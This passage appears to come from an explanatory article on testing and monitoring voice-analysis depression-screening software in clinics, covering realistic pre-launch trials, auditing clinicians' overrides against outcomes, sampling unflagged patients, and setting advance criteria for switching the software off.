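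A test like this is still artificial. Half of the speakers are depressed, compared with one in ten patients, and clinicians who notice this may ask more questions than usual. Sivaraman and colleagues recommend making experiments resemble the real workflow as closely as possible, and warn against assuming that results for one role of the software apply to another. If the score will appear as an alert during a telehealth call, staff should see it during a simulated call in at least part of the test, for instance with actors playing patients.

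### After launch

Software usually records how often staff overrule it, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they overrule the right flags. Suppose a flag leads to a referral unless the doctor overrules it, and two doctors each overrule 40 of 100 flags. About 23 of the 100 flagged patients are depressed. The first doctor overrules the flags for two of those 23, and the second overrules nine, about as many as picking at random would give.

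To tell them apart, the clinic has to find out what happened to patients whose flags the doctors overruled, for example by giving them all a questionnaire. The outcome must not depend on the score, as it would if everyone with a high score got extra sessions.

Patients without a flag need follow-up too. A clinic with 1,000 patients a month could give the PHQ-9 to a random tenth of the 695 who were not flagged. In the first month it should find about three depressed patients, so the true rate of depression among unflagged patients could be anywhere from 1% to 12%. After a year it should have found about 35 among 830, which narrows the range to about 3–6%. A rate well above that would suggest that the software works worse on these patients than in the published tests. If staff see the results case by case, they also get the feedback that most experiments lacked.

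Half of these measures are still proposals, and the evidence for the others comes from tasks that did not involve listening to anyone.

| Measure | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Show a flag and not an instruction | Randomised experiment with written summaries of crisis calls |
| Warn staff about errors | Experiment with 175 students judging images |
| Tell staff the outcomes | Comparison between studies by Berger and colleagues |
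| Record a judgement before the estimate | Experiments with conflicting results |
| Test staff behaviour before launch | Proposal for voice software; similar to tests of radiology software |
| Compare overrides with outcomes | Proposal |
| Follow up a sample of unflagged patients | Proposal |
| Never let a missing flag cancel a question | Proposal |

The first measure should cover more than wording. A clinic can let a voice score prompt a question or a questionnaire, but not by itself trigger a prescription, a call to the police, or a message to an employer or school. Such limits protect patients even when the reviewer is tired or wrong, because they reduce the harm a single mistake can cause.

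Before launch, the clinic should also write down which result would make it switch the software off, such as a rate of missed depression above 8% after a year. Once staff have reorganised their work around the flags, they will find it much easier to explain away a bad result than to stop using the software.
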